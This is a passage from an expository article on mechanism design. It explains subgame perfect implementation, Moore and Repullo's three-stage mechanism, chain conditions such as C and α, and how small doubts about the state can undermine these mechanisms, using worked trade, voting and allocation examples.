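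Without such limits, one Δ may not be enough. Suppose the good could be worth any amount v, the price always equals v, and a buyer with a large v announces 10. A half chance of getting the good is worth 5 if the good is worth 10, and v/2 if it is worth v. If the test price is halfway between these two values, the buyer pays (10 + v)/4 after a challenge instead of v. To deter the lie, Δ has to exceed (3v − 10)/4, which is 8 when v is 14, 72.5 when v is 100, and grows without bound as v rises.

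### Who receives the fines, and who must know what

After a successful challenge, the second agent receives exactly what the first agent pays. After a failed challenge, the first agent pays t(x) + Δ and the second receives t(x) − Δ, which leaves 2Δ. This money has to leave the group if there are only two agents, but with three or more it can go to an agent who takes no part in the dispute. That agent would then profit from a false challenge, as the third party does in the trade.

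With three or more agents, each also needs to know less about the others. In the phase that tests Ann, only the agent who may challenge her has to know her type. Bob can know Ann's type, Carl can know Bob's and Ann can know Carl's, and nobody needs to know everyone's. Bob does not need Carl's type to decide whether to challenge Ann, because the reward of Δ outweighs anything the rule could give him, and the penalty of Δ outweighs anything he could gain from a false challenge. Ann must still expect Bob to know her type, or she might risk lying.

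Moore and Repullo call this result "strong and surprising". With transferable money, a group can implement any choice rule as long as at least one other person knows each member's preferences. For the bridge, a household that would pay 100 can be made to contribute more than one that would pay 1, if a neighbour knows which is which. After a challenge, the household could choose between having the bridge for a payment of 50 and having no bridge. The neighbour must be certain, because Aghion and colleagues proved that arbitrarily small doubts about the state can bring back false equilibria.

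### The same three moves without fines

Moore and Repullo introduce the mechanism with an example of two people and two goods, without money. In the *Cobb-Douglas* state both people are willing to substitute one good for the other, and in the *Leontief* state both want fixed proportions. Moore and Repullo draw the example as a diagram, but it can also be worked out with numbers. Suppose there are ten units of each good, and a bundle is again worth the product of the two amounts in the Cobb-Douglas state and the smaller amount in the Leontief state. The pair wants the first person to get six units of each good in the Cobb-Douglas state and four of each in the Leontief state, with the rest going to the second person.

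The first person announces the state, either "Leontief" or "Cobb-Douglas". If the announcement is "Leontief", the game ends and the first person gets four units of each good. If it is "Cobb-Douglas", the second person can agree, which gives the first person six units of each good, or challenge. After a challenge, the first person chooses either nine units of one good and one of the other, or two units of each.

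| First person's bundle | Cobb-Douglas values (first, second) | Leontief values (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4, after "Leontief" | 16, 36 | 4, 6 |
| 6 and 6, after "Cobb-Douglas" and agreement | 36, 16 | 6, 4 |
| 9 and 1, after a challenge | 9, 9 | 1, 1 |
| 2 and 2, after a challenge | 4, 64 | 2, 8 |

In the Leontief state, the first person would like to claim "Cobb-Douglas" and get six of each good. But if challenged, the first person would choose two of each, which would raise the second person's utility from 4 to 8, so the second person challenges. The first person would end up with a utility of 2 and does better by telling the truth and getting 4. In the Cobb-Douglas state, the first person would respond to a challenge by choosing nine of one good and one of the other. That would lower the second person's utility from 16 to 9, so the second person agrees.

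No one-round mechanism can do this, because the rule is not monotonic. If the first person ranks a bundle no higher than six of each in the Cobb-Douglas state, the product of its two amounts is at most 36. Its smaller amount is then at most 6, so the first person also ranks it no higher than six of each in the Leontief state. The same holds for the second person and four of each.

The test bundles replace the fines. The bundle of two of each is bad for a first person who has lied and good for the second person who has exposed the lie, while the bundle of nine and one is bad for a second person who has challenged the truth. Moore and Repullo conclude that the mechanism does not need transferable utility, but it does need outcomes that punish one agent and reward the other and are more extreme than any the rule itself would choose. Without money, such outcomes may not exist. *Compromise by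 "multimatum"* (2026), a paper on two-person choices, notes that the general problem of which rules two agents can implement in subgame perfect equilibrium is still open.

### What the seller must believe about a buyer who has lied

The backward induction argument relies on a decision that the seller never faces if both parties are rational. In the high state, the theory predicts that a rational buyer announces "high". If the buyer announces "low" instead, the seller must still trust the buyer to choose rationally from the test pair.

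Subgame perfection requires this trust. Sun says the assumption treats mistakes as "one-shot deviations from rationality", which do not affect what the players expect of each other afterwards. Reinhard Selten justified it by supposing that otherwise rational players occasionally choose the wrong action by accident. The assumption is consistent, but the seller could also take the announcement as evidence that the buyer is confused. Reny (1995) showed in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* that rationality cannot remain a common belief in every possible play of a game. A claim is a *common belief* if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

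A buyer who lies may be rational and have wrongly expected the seller to accept. This buyer will still buy at 6 after a challenge, because that choice depends only on the buyer's own preferences, so the seller should challenge. The mechanism is at risk only if the seller suspects that the buyer would choose wrongly or refuse out of anger. Refusing lowers a high-value buyer's payoff by only 1 but the seller's by 24, from 15 to −9. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, analyse how such retaliation can make the mechanism fail.

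The mechanism works only if each party is sure enough of what the other will do. If the seller thinks that a high-value buyer would refuse with probability p, challenging is worth 15 − 24p on average and accepting is worth 10, so the seller challenges only if p is below 5/24, or about 21 per cent. If the seller challenges with probability c, lying is worth 4 − 5c to the buyer, who therefore prefers the truth only if c exceeds 80 per cent.

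A larger fine greatly strengthens the buyer's incentive to tell the truth, but it does less for the seller's incentive to challenge. With a fine of 24, the buyer prefers the truth when the chance of a challenge exceeds 20 per cent, and the seller would challenge when p is below 37 per cent. No fine can raise the seller's limit to one half, because the seller's possible loss grows along with the reward.

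Removing the seller's penalty, while keeping the reward and the buyer's fine at 9, would also make the seller more willing to challenge, since a challenge would then be profitable whenever p is below one third. But the penalty protects honest buyers. In the low state, the seller gains from a false challenge only if the probability that the buyer would mistakenly buy at 6 is above 79 per cent with the penalty, or 67 per cent without it.

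Moore and Repullo think the simple mechanism has an advantage over one-round games that rely on players avoiding inferior messages. They find it "rather compelling" that people will play the subgame perfect equilibrium when the agents take turns. The seller only has to predict one choice between two options. But the buyer making that choice has just done something unexpected, and common belief in rationality at the start of the game does not determine what the seller should predict.

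*Initial rationalizability* is the weaker assumption that players are rational and commonly believe this at the start, with no restriction on what they believe after a surprise. Under this assumption, the three-stage mechanism no longer guarantees the right price. A seller who sees a false "low" may decide that the buyer is unpredictable and accept it, and a buyer who expects this will lie. Chen and colleagues designed the simultaneous report mechanism to work under initial rationalizability.

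## Building a mechanism from rankings alone, without money

The three-stage mechanism needs fines, or bundles of goods that can serve as fines. A town choosing a library site or a club electing a president may have neither. The designer has only a fixed list of outcomes and some idea of how people might rank them. Moore and Repullo worked out what a game in stages can achieve with this little information. Their main condition concerns chains of outcomes linking an outcome the designer wants to rule out to a test pair.

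### A chain of outcomes

Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose one of four outcomes, a, b, x and y. Ann ranks them b, a, x, y in state 1 and b, a, y, x in state 2. Bob ranks them a, x, b, y in both states. The rule picks a in state 1 and b in state 2.

This rule is not monotonic. Ann likes the same two outcomes less than a in both states, and Bob's ranking does not change, so a monotonic rule would have to keep a in state 2. The only thing that changes is the order in which Ann ranks x and y, and the rule never picks either of them. A short game can still use this change:

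1. Ann names the state. If she names state 1, the outcome is a.
2. If she names state 2, Bob can accept, which makes the outcome b, or challenge.
3. After a challenge, Ann chooses between x and y.

In state 1, Ann would choose x after a challenge. Bob prefers x to b, so he would challenge a false claim that the state is 2. Ann prefers a to x, so she names state 1. In state 2, she would choose y after a challenge. Bob prefers b to y, so he would accept a claim that the state is 2. Ann makes that claim and gets b, her favourite. The game uses no payments or lotteries, and the designer does not need to know how strongly Ann or Bob prefers any outcome to another.

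*Condition C* states the general requirement. Take any two states θ and φ, and any outcome a that the rule picks in θ but not in φ. There must be a finite chain of outcomes a = a₀, a₁, …, aₗ, aₗ₊₁, and a named agent j(k) for each step from aₖ to aₖ₊₁, such that

- in state θ, agent j(k) likes aₖ at least as much as aₖ₊₁, for every k from 0 to l;
- in state φ, agent j(l) strictly prefers aₗ₊₁ to aₗ.

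The last two outcomes are a test pair, except that the agent may be indifferent between them in θ. The chains must also have a common maximum length. If a chain has only one step, its last outcome is the test allocation that monotonicity requires. Condition C also allows the reversal to come later in a longer chain.

For Ann and Bob, the chain from a to the test pair is a, x, y, with Ann named at both steps. The designer also needs a chain for b, which the rule picks in state 2 but not in state 1. That chain is b, y, x, with Bob named at the first step and Ann at the second. In the earlier example of two people trading two goods, the chain for the Cobb-Douglas outcome goes from six units of each good to nine of one and one of the other, then to two of each.

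The chain a, x, y comes from Ann's choices in the game. In state 1 the equilibrium outcome is a. Ann could avoid a by naming state 2, but this would lead to x, which she likes less. In state 2, naming state 2 no longer leads to x, because Ann would choose y over x at the end.

Moore and Repullo's proof applies the same reasoning to any game with a finite number of stages. Suppose a game implements the rule and an equilibrium in θ leads to a. The same strategies cannot be an equilibrium in φ, because the rule does not pick a there. Consider every point in the game that one agent can reach by changing a single move at the start, and the outcome that would follow in θ. There are two possibilities:

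- All these outcomes are still equilibrium outcomes from their points onward in φ. Then some agent must now gain by changing the first move, although the change did not pay in θ. That agent's ranking of a and the new outcome has reversed, and the chain is complete.
- One of the outcomes, a₁, is no longer an equilibrium outcome from its point onward. The agent who could have reached it in θ liked it no better than a, which gives the first step of the chain. The same argument then starts again from a₁.

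The game has a finite number of stages, so the argument must end in a reversal.

### When a chain is enough

Condition C does not guarantee that a mechanism exists. Suppose Bob also ranks b first in both states. The chain b, y, x still satisfies Condition C, with Ann named at both steps. But in state 1, neither Ann nor Bob would gain by deviating from play that leads to b, so any game that yields b in state 2 also has an equilibrium that yields b in state 1.

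For three or more agents, Moore and Repullo therefore add a requirement and call the result *Condition C+*. The designer must be able to choose a set B of outcomes that contains all the chains. In every state, each agent must have a favourite in B, no two agents may share a favourite, and no favourite may appear in a chain.

For two agents, *Condition C++* also requires a "bad" outcome. Both agents must like it strictly less than every outcome in the chains, and no better than either agent's favourites. The designer needs this outcome because, as with the two slips of paper in the trade, they can't tell from differing reports who lied, so they have to punish both agents.

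Both conditions are easier to meet if there is a good that people can divide and always want more of, such as grain. Each agent's favourite outcome is then to have all of it, so the favourites differ. The chains can consist of outcomes in which everybody gets some. With two agents, the bad outcome can be throwing all the grain away, if this is possible and both prefer the smallest share in any chain to nothing.

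Chains in such an economy are also short. If somebody's ranking of a against some y reverses, the chain is a, y. Otherwise the designer looks for a test pair x, y elsewhere. If at least one person likes a at least as much as x in θ, the chain is a, x, y. If everybody prefers x to a, the designer inserts an efficient outcome e that at least one person likes no better than a. That person prefers x to e. Because e is efficient, moving to x must make somebody else worse off, so somebody else prefers e to x. The chain is then a, e, x, y, and the mechanism needs three stages.

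Moore and Repullo apply this result to two partners who share the returns of a risky project. The partners see the returns, but a court does not. A partner who has lost money becomes less willing to take risks and may choose differently between two gambles, so those gambles can serve as the test pair. The bad outcome is a payment so uncertain that both partners would rather have any other outcome.

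### The general mechanism

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl have to share a harvest, and a, b, x and y are now four ways of dividing it that give everybody something. Ann ranks these four as before, and each of them would most like to have the whole harvest. Moore and Repullo prove their result with a mechanism that starts as follows.

1. Each person writes down a state, an outcome that the rule allows in that state, and a whole number, which may be zero.
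2. If all three name the same state and outcome, that outcome takes effect.
3. If exactly one person dissents, the others' outcome still takes effect, unless the rule would not pick it in the dissenter's state and the dissenter is the agent named at the first step of the chain. In that case there is another round.
4. In all other cases, whoever wrote the highest number chooses any outcome in B, including the whole harvest.

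In the next round, each person either raises a flag or writes a number.

- If all or all but one raise a flag, the dissenter chooses any outcome in B.
- If all or all but one write zero, the outcome is x, unless the agent named at this step of the chain wrote something else. That agent can move the outcome on to y, or, in a longer chain, move the game to another round.
- Otherwise whoever wrote the highest number chooses.

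Suppose the state is 2, but all three have written "state 1" and a. Ann can dissent by naming state 2. In the next round, everybody writing zero is not an equilibrium, because Ann prefers y to x and can get y by writing 1. Ann writing 1 is not an equilibrium either, because Bob or Carl could then write 2 and take the harvest. A contest over numbers is not an equilibrium, since a loser could always write a higher one. In the only equilibrium, everybody raises a flag and Ann then takes the harvest. She therefore gains by dissenting, so the shared false report is not an equilibrium.

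If the true state is 1, a false dissent can lead to a round in which everybody writes zero. The outcome is then x, which Ann likes less than a, and the only change she could make on her own would give her y, which she likes even less, so she has no reason to dissent. In longer chains, the same reasoning works backwards from the last round.

The truthful equilibrium depends on what Ann expects after a dissent. If everybody raises a flag, no single person can change the result, so raising flags is an equilibrium in state 1 too. If Ann expected flags, she would dissent even from a true report. Moore and Repullo prove that a truthful equilibrium exists and that no equilibrium leads to a wrong outcome, but the rules do not ensure that people will expect zeros.

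The version for two agents replaces some of these contests with the bad outcome, which takes effect if the two name different outcomes or if only one raises a flag. When the rule allows several outcomes in one state, the agents may choose at random between two acceptable outcomes, fail to match, and end up with the bad one. Ogaku (2025), in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, also points out that agents in the general mechanism must coordinate on one of the acceptable outcomes.

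### Closing the gap

Condition C is necessary but not sufficient, and Condition C+ is sufficient but not necessary. For instance, the rule in the first example, with Ann and Bob, violates C+ because Ann's favourite outcome, b, is one the rule itself picks, yet the three-stage game implements the rule. *Subgame perfect implementation: A necessary and almost sufficient condition* (Abreu and Sen, 1990) narrowed this gap with *Condition α*.

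Condition α keeps the chain and adds two requirements. First, in state φ, no agent in the chain may already have their favourite outcome when it is their turn to move on, because an agent leaves an outcome only to get something better. This rules out the chain b, y, x when both Ann and Bob like b best. Second, if a chain has more than one step and its last outcome is the favourite, in φ, of everybody except the last agent in the chain, different agents must take the last two steps.

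Every rule that a staged game can implement satisfies Condition α. With three or more agents, a staged game can implement any rule that satisfies both Condition α and no veto power. Condition α therefore plays the same role for staged games as monotonicity does for one-round games.

*Subgame perfect implementation: A full characterization* (Vartiainen 2007) uses an election example to show how a chain can work without any divisible good. Voters 1 and 2 always rank five candidates a, b, c, d, e. Voter 3 ranks them e, c, b, a, d in state 1 and b, c, e, a, d in state 2. The Borda count gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, so a wins in state 1 with 9 points to b's 8, and b wins in state 2 with 10 points to a's 9. The chain is a, d, e, b, and voters 3, 1 and 3 take its steps in that order.

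A simple game follows from this chain. Voter 3 accepts a or refuses. If voter 3 refuses, voter 1 either chooses d or lets voter 3 choose between e and b.

- In state 1, voter 3 would choose e, so voter 1 would choose d. Voter 3 likes a better than d and accepts a.
- In state 2, voter 3 would choose b, which voter 1 likes better than d, so voter 1 would let voter 3 choose. Voter 3 therefore refuses a, and b wins.

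Now suppose candidate d withdraws. With three points for a first place, a still wins in state 1, by 6 to 5, and b wins in state 2, by 7 to 6. But a game in stages can no longer implement the rule. Voter 1's threat to choose d made voter 3 accept a in state 1. Without d, a is voter 3's last choice in that state, so voter 3 will accept a only if every refusal leads back to a. Refusing then achieves nothing in state 2 either, and voters 1 and 2 are happy with a, so a is also an equilibrium outcome in state 2, where b should win.

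Vartiainen found the exact condition for subgame perfect implementation with three or more agents, which has two parts. *Unanimity* means that the rule must allow any outcome that is every agent's favourite among those the mechanism can produce. *Condition α\** is Condition α with a limit on how far the rule can favour one agent. Suppose agents 1 and 2 like a and b equally and better than everything else. Agent 3 ranks the options d, e, c, a, b in state 1 and c, d, e, b, a in state 2. The rule picks a in state 1 and c in state 2.

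This rule satisfies Condition α because voter 3's ranking of a and b reverses. But only voter 3 wants to leave a in state 2, and the game can let voter 3 reach only outcomes that voter 3 ranks no higher than a in state 1, which are a and b. In state 2, voter 3 would choose b and the others would not object, so the game has an equilibrium with outcome b, which the rule does not allow. Condition α\* excludes this rule.

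| Condition | Number of agents | What it requires | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | any | a chain to a reversal | every rule that a staged game implements satisfies it |
| C+ | three or more | C, plus separate favourites that no chain uses | a mechanism exists |
| C++ | two | C+, plus an outcome that is bad for both | a mechanism exists |
| α | three or more | a chain in which nobody leaves a favourite | necessary, and sufficient together with no veto power |
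| α\* and unanimity | three or more | α, plus limits where the other agents agree | necessary and sufficient |

If nobody is ever indifferent, the requirement about the last two steps is unnecessary and α\* equals α. If the rule also picks each outcome in at least one state, unanimity follows automatically. Vartiainen also reports that, in elections where voters can have any strict ranking, mechanisms that may use lotteries can implement plurality voting with a runoff but not any voting rule that awards points by rank.

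### A dispute about market outcomes

Moore and Repullo's last application was the *Walrasian rule*, which picks the allocations a competitive market would produce. This rule can violate monotonicity when one person ends up with the whole supply of a good. They concluded that a game in stages could implement it in an exchange economy with ordinary continuous preferences. Bochet (2003) disputes this with a counterexample in *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence*.

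Two people each own two units of each of two goods. The first good costs 2 and the second costs 1, so each person has 6 to spend. Person 2 values the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and therefore likes every bundle that costs 6 equally. In state 1, person 1 values the first good at 1 per unit, and the second at 1 per unit up to four units and 1/3 per unit after that. Person 1 therefore buys four units of the second good and one of the first, which leaves three units of the first good for person 2, and the market clears.

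In state 2, person 1 values every unit of the second good at 1. A bundle of five units of the second good and half a unit of the first would also cost 6 and would be worth 5.5 to person 1, compared with 5 for the state 1 bundle. The state 1 allocation is therefore no longer a market outcome. But only four units of the second good exist, and person 1 ranks all the available bundles the same way in both states, so there is no reversal and no chain.

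The theorem still holds, because Moore and Repullo count two states as different only if somebody ranks the feasible outcomes differently. Bochet's two states therefore count as one, and the Walrasian rule does not fit the framework because it depends on how people rank bundles that the economy cannot supply. Bochet shows that the problem disappears if indifference curves have no kinks, since any preference change that matters then also changes how someone ranks feasible bundles. Another solution is to let people choose only among bundles that the economy could supply. Person 1's best choice at the original prices is then four units of the second good and one of the first in both states.

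### Integer games and designs without them

The contest over numbers is an integer game, a device economists also criticise in one-round mechanisms. It ensures that no wrong outcome is an equilibrium, but the theory does not predict what people would do once in the contest. Moore and Repullo themselves call the agents' choices in the general mechanism "unconvincingly rich" and say they present it to show what is possible, not what is realistic. Glazer and Perry (1996) complain that most mechanisms in the literature are very complicated and depend on agents taking unlikely actions. They offer a sequential mechanism that implements rules approximately.

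Vartiainen mentions the usual defence that a result about every possible rule needs an abstract mechanism. The criticism also doesn't apply to the proofs that a rule must satisfy Conditions C and α, because they do not use integers. A designer who finds no chain can therefore stop looking for a mechanism, but one who finds a chain still needs a game that people can play. A chain can sometimes be turned directly into a few moves, as in the games for Ann and Bob and for the five candidates, which have no integers.

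Recent work has looked for simple games that implement one particular rule. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) uses money but not integers or fines. One person sets a price for each option, and the prices must add up to zero. The other chooses an option and pays its price to the first. In the trade between buyer and seller, the options are "sale" and "no sale". In the high state, the seller charges 7 for a sale and −7 for no sale, so the buyer gets 7 either way. If the buyer strictly preferred one option, the seller could charge slightly more for it. In equilibrium the buyer chooses the sale, since otherwise the seller would charge slightly less for it.

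The good therefore sells for 7 in the high state and, by the same reasoning, for 5 in the low state. This splits the gains evenly, which the two-stage game with a fixed asking price could not do. But the mechanism cannot produce the contract prices of 14 and 10 with these two options. Requiring the prices to add up to a number other than zero shifts both sale prices by the same amount, so they still differ by 2 instead of the required 4. Echenique and Núñez guarantee only that the group will choose an efficient option, not that it will share the gains in any way the designer likes.

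The mechanism extends to larger groups, where each person sets prices for the next and the last person chooses. Echenique and Núñez show that it still selects the efficient option if the chooser settles for an option slightly below the best and the person setting the prices expects the worst of these near-best choices. *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026) also uses prices set in sequence to implement efficient choices in groups of any size.

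Ogaku extends Price and Choose from a finite list of options to the infinitely many ways in which insurers can divide a loss. The insurers post price schedules one after another, and the last one picks a division. Every equilibrium maximises the sum of their utilities in money terms, even if they disagree about how likely large losses are. They do not announce acceptable divisions simultaneously, which avoids the coordination problem in the general mechanism. But each insurer must know how the others assess the risks, and a guaranteed payment must be worth the same to an insurer whatever share of the loss it bears.

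The "multimatum" in Echenique and Núñez's *Compromise by "multimatum"* needs no money. Suppose two people must place a library on a street one kilometre long. One wants it at the western end and the other at the eastern end. The western resident offers a set of locations. The eastern resident either picks a location from it or proposes another set, at least as long in total, from which the western resident must choose.

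If the western resident offers only the western 400 metres, the eastern resident can reject the offer and propose the eastern 400 metres. The western resident would then choose the point 600 metres from the western end. If the western resident offers the western 500 metres, the eastern resident can get the midpoint by accepting or rejecting, so the library goes there. In general, the game implements a compromise that makes the less satisfied person as satisfied as possible. A person's satisfaction is the share of locations they like no better than the chosen one.

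This rule is not monotonic. If the eastern resident's favourite location moves to the midpoint, the compromise moves to a point a third of a kilometre from the western end, although the midpoint has not fallen in either resident's ranking. The rule also violates Condition C++, because no location is bad for both residents. The general two-person problem remains open, but the multimatum shows that a bad outcome is not always necessary.

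The designer still has to decide how to measure a set of options. Length is an obvious measure for a street, but policies or candidates may have no natural measure, and different measures lead to different compromises.

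## Checking what small doubts about the state do

All the mechanisms so far assume complete information, but two people who inspect the same good will occasionally disagree about its quality. Aghion and colleagues replaced complete information with private signals that are almost always right. They showed that even very rare errors can remove the truthful equilibrium of the three-stage mechanism and create equilibria with the wrong price.

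In Aghion and colleagues' model, people have doubts only about the state. The good is still worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, and both parties care about what they announce only for its effect on the outcome. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine had already shown that equilibrium predictions stricter than Nash's can fail if a few players might have unusual motives, such as a taste for telling the truth, but Aghion and colleagues do not need such players.

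### A seller who believes the buyer

Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the buyer and seller each receive a signal, "high" or "low". In the high state, both signals are high with probability 1 − ε − ε², and the buyer's is high while the seller's is low with probability ε. The other two combinations each have probability ε²/2. The low state mirrors this. The probabilities for ε = 0.01 are as follows.

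| Buyer's signal, seller's signal | Probability in the high state | Probability in the low state |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | 98.99% | 0.005% |
| high, low | 1% | 0.005% |
| low, high | 0.005% | 1% |
| low, low | 0.005% | 98.99% |

The buyer's signal is wrong once in 10,000 cases and the seller's about once in 100, so if the signals differ, the buyer's is almost certainly right.

Suppose that the parties use the three-stage mechanism with a fine of 9, and that the buyer always reports truthfully. A seller with a high signal is initially 99 per cent sure that the state is high. If the buyer then announces "low", the seller infers that the buyer's signal was low. A high seller signal and a low buyer signal occur together with probability 0.005 per cent in the high state and 1 per cent in the low state, so the seller now believes that the state is low with probability 1/1.005, or 99.5 per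 cent. The seller therefore accepts, as in the low state under complete information.

A buyer with a high signal can foresee this. Announcing "high" means paying 14 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14, while announcing "low" brings a gain of about 4. The buyer therefore lies, which contradicts the assumption that the buyer always reports truthfully. Under complete information, the seller would recognise the lie, but here the seller treats the announcement as evidence about the good's value. More accurate signals do not help, since the seller's belief in the low state rises to 99.95 per cent when ε is 0.001.

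This rules out a truthful equilibrium in *pure strategies*, in which nobody chooses at random. Aghion and colleagues also prove that, even with *mixed strategies*, in which players may randomise, no sequence of equilibria approaches truthful play as ε goes to zero. In truthful play, the buyer reports honestly and a seller with a high signal challenges every "low". If such a seller nearly always challenged, the buyer would strictly prefer the truth and never lie, but then the seller would have no reason to challenge.

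This result is weaker than it may seem, because the buyer's lies can still become rare. In one equilibrium at ε = 0.01, a buyer with a high signal lies 3.9 per cent of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges 81 per cent of "low" announcements. Of the "low" announcements this seller hears, 79 per cent are lies, which makes challenging and accepting equally good for the seller. A lie has an 80 per cent chance of being challenged, which makes lying and honesty equally good for the buyer. As ε shrinks, lies become rarer in proportion and the price is nearly always right, although the challenge rate stays near 80 per cent. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that mixed equilibria might still lead to the right outcome. They emphasise truth-telling because it is simple for the players and because implementation theory has mostly studied pure strategies.

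Both results extend to the general mechanism, in which each of two agents announces a type and the other may dispute it. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their own type, whatever the others report. If the rule is not strategy-proof, some arbitrarily small perturbation leaves no pure equilibrium in which both agents announce their own types truthfully. The mixed-strategy result holds for every rule, even a strategy-proof one, because truthful reporting there also requires the second agent to report what their own signal shows about the first agent's type. A second agent who trusts the first agent's announcement will repeat it instead. For a strategy-proof rule, this failure to report truthfully need not change the outcome.

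### A buyer who always announces "low"

A different pattern of errors causes a worse problem. In the high state, both signals are high with probability 1 − ε², and each of the other three combinations has probability ε²/3. In the low state, the signals differ with probability ε, with each party equally likely to have the wrong one, and both are wrong with probability ε². If ε is 0.01 and the signals differ, the state is low with probability 99.3 per cent.

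Aghion and colleagues show that there is then an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low", the seller never challenges, and the buyer would respond to any challenge by taking the half chance. In this equilibrium the good always sells for 10, even when it is worth 14 and both signals are high.

Under complete information, the plan to take the half chance was an empty threat. With small doubts about the state, the buyer can interpret the challenge as a sign that the seller's signal was low. A buyer with a high signal who believes this thinks the good is almost certainly worth 10 and prefers the half chance. The seller therefore expects to lose 9 by challenging.

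This is a *sequential equilibrium*, which extends subgame perfection to players with private information. At every point, each player must make the best choice given their beliefs about what the others know. After an unexpected move, those beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes' rule would give as players' mistakes became ever rarer. The definition does not restrict which mistakes are more likely. For the buyer's belief to justify the half chance, a seller with a low signal must be more than 200 times as likely to challenge by mistake as a seller with a high signal. If ε is 0.001, the ratio must exceed 2,000.

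This belief is odd because it supposes that sellers with less reason to challenge will challenge far more often. Aghion and colleagues considered whether *forward induction* would exclude it. Under this principle, players should not attribute a surprising move to someone who could not gain from it. A seller with either signal would gain from a challenge if the buyer responded by buying, so forward induction does not rule out that the challenger had the low signal.

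The equilibrium depends on the buyer learning about the good from the seller. With the first pattern of errors, a buyer with a high signal who thought the seller's signal was low would still be 99.5 per cent sure that the state was high, and would buy at 6.

### The general theorem

Aghion and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the three-stage mechanism. If a finite staged mechanism implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame perfect equilibrium under complete information, then there is a sequence of perturbations, with errors shrinking to zero, and a matching sequence of sequential equilibria whose outcome in some state does not approach the one the rule prescribes.

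The proof combines Maskin's argument with a particular perturbation. In the trade it works like this:

1. Because the pricing rule violates monotonicity, the strategies that produce a sale at 10 in the low state are also a Nash equilibrium in the high state, where they include the buyer's empty threat to take the half chance.
2. The perturbation introduces errors only in the low state. With probability ε, exactly one player, chosen at random, receives a high signal while everyone else receives a low one. In the high state, all signals are correct.
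3. A player with a low signal then knows the state. A player with a high signal is nearly sure that the state is high, but might be the one with the wrong signal.
4. Everyone starts by playing the low-state strategies. If another player departs from them, a player with a high signal concludes that the state is low and that everyone else has a low signal. Such beliefs are consistent if players with low signals make mistakes far more often than players with high signals.
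5. After such a surprise, the low-state strategies are best replies, because they are subgame perfect in the low state. The threat is no longer empty.

In the trade with ε = 0.01, a buyer with a high signal is at first 99.5 per cent sure that the state is high, but after a challenge is sure that it is low. If there are more than two states, everyone knows when a state other than high or low has occurred.

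These doubts are small at every level of belief. When all signals are correct, each player thinks the true state very likely, thinks it very likely that the others do too, and so on. Under the theorem, a designer who cannot rule out any small perturbation cannot guarantee the intended outcome. Some small perturbations may create no bad equilibrium, and even where one exists, people may not play it.

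Aghion and colleagues extend the theorem to mechanisms in which players name whole numbers, provided that a best reply always exists. The extension covers Moore and Repullo's general mechanism under standard assumptions, so the theorem also applies to designs that use only rankings.

For some monotonic rules, a one-round mechanism can pass the same test. It can do so with at least three agents if the rule satisfies no veto power and a slightly stronger version of monotonicity, and if in every state each agent likes some outcome less than the one the rule selects. The designer uses that worse outcome to punish an agent whose report differs from everyone else's. Truth-telling is then strictly best for each agent, so it remains best when doubts are small. Under these conditions, adding stages brings no benefit that survives every small doubt about the state.

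### The same problem in one-round games

In *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, Chung and Ely (2002) had already found the same weakness in the other main way to avoid the monotonicity requirement, which is to assume, as Palfrey and Srivastava do, that nobody uses inferior ("dominated") messages.

In their example, which uses three outcomes, Ann ranks c above a above b in both states. Bob ranks a, b, c in state 1 and a, c, b in state 2. The rule picks a in state 1 and c in state 2, which violates monotonicity. Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column:

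| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | a | a |
| Ann: bottom | b | c |

In state 2, "left" is dominated for Bob, because it can only give him b where "right" would give c. He chooses "right", Ann chooses "bottom", and the outcome is c. In state 1, "right" is dominated instead, so Bob chooses "left", Ann chooses "top", and the outcome is a.

Playing "top" and "left" is also a Nash equilibrium in state 2, and only the assumption about dominated messages excludes it. Suppose Bob is nearly sure that the state is 2 but thinks it could be 1. If Ann played "bottom" in state 1 and "top" in state 2, "left" would be strictly better for him. So "left" is no longer dominated, and the equilibrium with outcome a survives however small his doubt is.

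Chung and Ely prove that this happens for every mechanism of this kind if the rule is not monotonic and people have strict preferences over everything that affects them. The proof for staged games uses nearly the same perturbation but also requires checking that the players' choices are best replies at every point of the game.

### If people know their own preferences

Bob is unsure of his own ranking of b and c, and the buyer who takes the half chance after a challenge is unsure what the good is worth to him. A defender of these mechanisms can reply that people usually know what they want and are uncertain only about others, an assumption economists call *private values*.

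Chung and Ely show that with private values, a message that is dominated under complete information stays dominated, however uncertain people are about each other. But they doubt that the assumption of private values fits many contracts. In their example, a worker's effort determines an employer's future profit, which the employer observes imperfectly and suspects the worker knows more about. The same problem arises in the trade if quality depends on the seller's care, because the seller may know about a hidden defect that the buyer has missed. Private values fit better when the buyer's value depends on the buyer's own plans for the good.

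In *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, Peter Eccles and Nora Wegner apply the private-values restriction to staged games with two players. They prove that if the players move in turn and there are only two stages, any rule the game implements under complete information is still implemented when the players have small doubts about the state. For example, in the game where the seller either sells at 10 or asks for 13, suppose the buyer knows the value and the seller's signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Asking for 13 then gives a seller with a high signal an expected 0.99 × 13 = 12.87, and a seller with a low signal only 0.13. The seller therefore asks for 13 after a high signal and sells at 10 after a low one.

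If instead the seller knows the value and the buyer has the imperfect signal, the buyer may take a price of 13 as evidence of low quality and refuse. The seller then sells at 10 in both states. Eccles and Wegner give a similar example with wages. A firm that knows more than its workers about their outside options may have to offer everyone the high wage, because a low offer would convince workers that they could do better elsewhere.

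Private values often do not protect the mechanism when it has three or more stages. In the three-stage mechanism, they remove the equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low". A buyer who knows that the good is worth 14 will buy it at 6, so a seller with a high signal will challenge. But there is still no truthful pure equilibrium, because the seller would believe a truthful buyer over a contrary signal.

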